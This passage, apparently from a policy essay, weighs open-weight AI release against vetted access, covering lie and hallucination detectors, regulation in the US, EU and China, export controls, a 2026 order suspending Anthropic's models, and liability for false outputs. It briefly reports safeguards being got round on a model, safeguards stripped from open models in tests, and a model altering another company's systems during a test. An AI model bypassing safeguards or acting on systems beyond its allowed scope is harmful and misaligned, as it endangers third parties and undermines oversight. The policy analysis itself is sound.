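Some of the clearest research benefits concern false outputs. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave true and false statements to open models and recorded the activity inside the network, which required access to the weights. A small classifier trained on these recordings predicted which statements were true with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model.

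Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested classifiers of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways, for example to statements containing "not". Such a classifier may have learned something that usually accompanies truth in its training examples instead of truth itself.

Later work has been more promising. Oscar Obeso and colleagues, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. With Llama 3.3 70B, their detector gave a randomly chosen invented item a higher score than a genuine one about 90% of the time. A method that needs more computation, generating several answers and checking whether they agree in meaning, did so 71% of the time.

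Vetted access could have been enough for most of this research. A host could let approved researchers read a model's internal activity on its servers, and Anthropic's staff have done similar work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tampering tests by Hossain and colleagues, which covered 21 open models, would have been harder to arrange, because every developer would have had to let outsiders remove its models' safeguards and publish the results.

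Public weights also make independent checking easier. Levinstein and Herrmann didn't need a developer's permission to test a published claim, which they found flawed. A company that chooses who may study its models could turn away likely critics.

However, none of these studies required the most capable model of its time. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to abstain, and *Deep Ignorance* trained its own small models from scratch. All this research would still have been possible if only the strongest models had been withheld. Withholding them would hinder research more when the behaviour in question appears only in those models, because it cannot be studied in small ones.

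### Power and poorer countries

The argument that open models prevent a concentration of power is hard to test. Nagle and Yue's figures show that closed models still dominated in 2025, even though free alternatives existed. They don't show how much more dominant closed models would have been without those alternatives, or what the developers of closed models would have charged.

Events in June 2026 provide some evidence. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. People who had lost access could switch at once to an open model, though a weaker one, so one government's decision had less effect than it would have had if all models were closed. But the timing doesn't show how many users switched.

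The advantage of public weights for poorer countries is clearest from looking at who gets vetted access. According to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of an Anthropic post, the programme added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care. That probably leaves most countries without a member. A water company in one of those countries can download an open model without being vetted.

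It also needs a computer that can run the model. The noze article mentions software that runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the weights from disk, which makes it slower. That might be enough for a clinic with a few questions a day, but not for a busy public service. Most organisations would do better to pay a host. At the prices above, 1,000 tasks a month would cost $680 with GLM-5.3 and $2,340 with Opus 5.

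Such a difference in price could decide whether a small organisation uses AI at all, but a low price is not evidence that the organisation gets better results. To show that, researchers would need to compare similar clinics or schools with and without an open model, including the harm from any false answers. Until they do, the benefit to poorer countries is plausible but unmeasured.

### Which benefits need public weights

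Many of these benefits would be available with narrower access, if developers offered it:

| Benefit | Narrowest access that could provide it |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws in important software | Vetted access to a hosted model |
| Adapting a model to a language or profession | Hosted fine-tuning |
| Studying a model's internal activity | Vetted research access |
| Analysing data that must not leave the building | A private copy, perhaps through verified download |
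| Keeping a version that nobody can withdraw | A private copy |
| Choosing between competing hosts | A licence for several companies to run the model |
| Using or studying a model without anyone's permission | Public weights |

Only the last benefit requires public weights. Vetted access could provide the others, but only if a developer is willing to approve people and does so in time. Hugging Face was the kind of defender that a vetted programme should serve, but it was not in OpenAI's programme when it needed help. Comparing open release with an ideal system of vetted access therefore understates how useful public weights are now. As vetted access improves, the case for publishing weights becomes weaker, except for people whom no company or government is likely to approve.

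Some of the benefits also don't depend on publishing a model immediately. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 about four weeks after Zhipu published it. If Zhipu had held the weights back for two weeks, as it later did with GLM-5.3, they would still have been available in time. If the delay had been six months, Hugging Face would have had to analyse the log with an older, weaker open model.

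## What rules on release can achieve

A government can forbid developers in its territory to publish a model's weights, but it cannot bind developers abroad or recall weights that are already public. A rule on release can therefore prevent the public from getting a model with a dangerous capability only if it covers most of the developers who could publish such a model and takes effect before any of them publishes one.

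Suppose, with invented numbers, that six developers in several countries can each train a model with a certain hacking skill, and that each has a 20% chance of publishing the model within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. A national rule that stops two of them lowers the chance to 59%, and an international agreement that stops five lowers it to 20%. The national rule places its full burden on that country's developers and their customers, although most of the risk remains.

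### How governments have weighed the question

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on internet policy, published the first major American assessment. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* considered the marginal risk of publishing weights and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act. NTIA was judging the models of 2024, before open models had serious hacking skills. CAISI's tests of Chinese models now provide some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted.

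The Trump administration went further in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which encourages open models. It reasoned that startups can use them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data in-house, and that researchers need them. It also thought open models could become world standards, and wanted those standards to be American. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models. The argument about standards is a reason to have good American open models, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to publish.

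The European Union's AI Act gives free and open-source models a partial exemption. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The EU has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026).

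The limit of 10²⁵ calculations is a rough measure of danger. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token for each weight in use. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion weights at a time. A model of that design would reach the limit only after training on about 42 trillion tokens, so an efficient model could be good at hacking and still fall below it. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) recommends relying more on such tests of ability.

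De Gregorio also found the term "free and open-source" ambiguous. A strict reading would exclude nearly every open-weight model, because developers rarely publish their training data, while a loose one might let risky models escape scrutiny. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't require developers to publish the data, but they exclude licences that restrict who may use the model or for what purpose. GLM-5.3's licence, which has a special condition for very large firms, would probably not qualify.

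Even where the duties apply, they have most of their effect before a model is published. The EU's rules can require a developer to test a model, but they give regulators little control over copies already downloaded.

In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and for AI that is secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Chinese officials haven't yet decided how to balance openness and control. They could have stopped DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot from publishing their models, so they evidently considered the risk acceptable. Open releases had also brought Chinese companies foreign users, investment and talent, and put pressure on American rivals' prices.

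Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because people in China would still have to spread their message on platforms the state watches closely. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to change it. China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed it by the end of 2025. But that assessment applies to public services in China and does not control what people abroad do with downloaded weights.

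### American rules in December 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review for new models. By mid-October the administration had not published the review's framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models the review covered. Open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

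MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to exempting open-weight models from the review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing the first model but not the second. Defenders of the exemption reply that reviewing safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can strip safeguards from closed models too. This is true but understates the difference, since the host of a closed model can watch for such attempts. A better answer is that reviewers can test an open model with its refusals already removed, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

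Three serious AI bills are before Congress, and none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The last column below is an inference from those powers and depends on which models the final texts cover.

| Bill | Main requirement | Likely effect on open weights |
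|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards | Publication stays the default, unless the government steps in first |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval before release | The developer would need permission to publish the weights |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models inside companies against official standards | The government could stop publication, and the developer might be liable for what copies do |

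All three would affect open models mainly before they are published. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An emergency order could shut down a hosted model within hours, but would leave private copies of an open model running.

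The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would burden open developers more, because they can't see or correct what modified copies do. De Gregorio made the same objection to SB 1047, a Californian proposal, and suggested protecting developers from liability if they follow good testing and release practices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) also proposes a safe harbour for American open-weight models.

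Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will have time to match today's best closed models and then improve for at least another 11 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

State laws already fill part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

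Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to block than it is today. If so, the bill fits badly with Amodei's public call for mandatory tests.

Any licensing law could also face a constitutional challenge. Courts haven't settled whether model weights count as speech, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises Congress to build in free-speech protections regardless. The essay *Responsibility follows control* would allow the government to block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Under that test, the case for blocking a model is much stronger if it helps novices make a pandemic virus than if it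 writes phishing emails.

Hedlin proposes paying developers instead of restricting them. The federal government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. These payments could reward tamper-resistant safeguards, which the market currently doesn't. But nobody yet knows how to build tamper-resistant safeguards against hacking, so for now the government might have to pay for models without them or not pay at all.

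### Export controls before and after publication

Export controls work best while the weights are still on the developer's servers, because the government knows who has to follow them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it excluded published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

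After a model is published, a government can act only on what people need to obtain or run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy names two that American law can reach: the large cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face. MacCarthy thinks a ban would make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary firms as other illicit goods. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would stop only legitimate users, because people share published weights worldwide within minutes.

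Both are partly right, and the size of the model matters. A criminal who needs a hundred specialised chips will probably have to rent them, and a cloud company can refuse. A small model can run on a personal computer without any cloud company's consent. Cloud companies would also struggle to recognise a banned model after someone had fine-tuned and renamed it. State-backed hackers, who may have their own hardware or use foreign clouds, would be least affected.

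An article on the legal site Just Security adds that licences for open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access. Licensing would also do little about domestic misuse. Another Just Security article raises the same concern as Hedlin, that users would turn to Chinese models.

The United States can also punish a foreign developer by putting it on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the Treasury secretary said such listings were under consideration (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The United States listed Zhipu in January 2025, but Zhipu still trained and published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A listing may slow a company, but it doesn't stop people from downloading its models.

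Chinese restrictions on releasing new weights would probably have a larger effect, since most of the capable open models are Chinese. Uren suspected in July that both governments would soon end the supply of such models, but Chinese companies have since published Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. MacCarthy wants the two countries to cooperate on narrow dangers, as they already do against online scam centres. MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more to bargain with if every model had to pass a US safety review before entering the American market.

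### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department forbade access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), the commerce secretary said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's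 "alignment" with American interests.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models but says the process must be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The directive came without details of the security concern. Anthropic also found that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

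That finding weakens the case for the order, though it comes from the company that the order harmed. It also covers only the behaviour in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show that other models could match everything Mythos 5 could do.

Supporters of open models drew a different lesson. Resilient Cyber argues that no order can take away a downloaded copy, so businesses that need continuity should keep one. It adds that restricting hosted models drives attackers to private copies, where no company can see them. Graylin and Rosenwasser share the Stimson Center's worry that foreign governments will stop relying on American AI. They recommend keeping American models open to the world and regulating them at home.

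Graylin and Rosenwasser also present the release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. The order may have influenced how Zhipu advertised the model, but a company can't train a model overnight. They report that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have other causes, such as price, because it began long before June.

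People who want to keep weights private can cite the same events, in which a government stopped a hosted model in an evening and got its safeguards changed within three weeks. It could not have done either if the weights had been published. This power is valuable if officials use it well, but the June order is poor evidence that they will.

### Who answers for a false output

Rules on release do little about hallucination, because closed models can also state falsehoods. The law mostly deals with falsehoods after they cause harm, by deciding who pays for it. Three parties may be involved: the developer who trained the model, the deployer who offers it to others (such as an airline with a chatbot), and the user who relies on the answer.

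| Party | What it controls | When it is most likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and warnings | It sells or hosts the model, or conceals a known fault |
| Deployer | The choice of model, fine-tuning, search tools and checks | It gives customers the false answer as its own information |
| User | Whether to check the answer before acting | It passes the answer on to a court, client or patient |

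In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. By that reasoning, a company that deploys a chatbot on its website is responsible for what the chatbot tells customers, whether the company rents the model or downloads it.

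In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist found that this was untrue and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and partly because Walters had not shown fault or loss. The developer of a downloadable model is even less involved in the answer, since it neither generates the text nor sees it. But it can't be sure that users will see its warnings, because the deployer designs the interface.

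Users can be liable too, like the lawyers who filed invented citations. The United States has no federal law on liability for AI errors, so courts are working out the rules case by case.

### The new European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

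The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company then builds that software into a commercial product, the company is liable for its defects and the original developer is not.

Suppose a volunteer group publishes a medical model, a company sells an app based on it, and the app states ten times the safe dose of a drug. A patient injured by that dose could claim against the company but not the volunteers. If a clinic had downloaded the model and fine-tuned it substantially, the clinic might count as the manufacturer. It could also face an ordinary negligence claim for failing to check the dose.

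It is harder to say how courts will treat a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Publishing the weights free of charge doesn't by itself make the activity non-commercial. A licence that restricts use may also fall outside what the directive means by free and open-source software. Companies such as Meta and Zhipu therefore can't safely assume the exemption covers them.

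Many false outputs fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not have helped the Air Canada passenger. It also does not count information as such as a product. A manufacturer could argue that a wrong dose is merely false information, while the patient could argue that the software that generated it is defective. Courts will have to decide which is right.

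Proof may be the greatest practical difficulty. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The host of a model may have a record of the conversation and of which version of the model produced it. But when a clinic or app company runs a private copy, only that clinic or company can have those records, and if it kept none, the patient may be unable to show what the model said.
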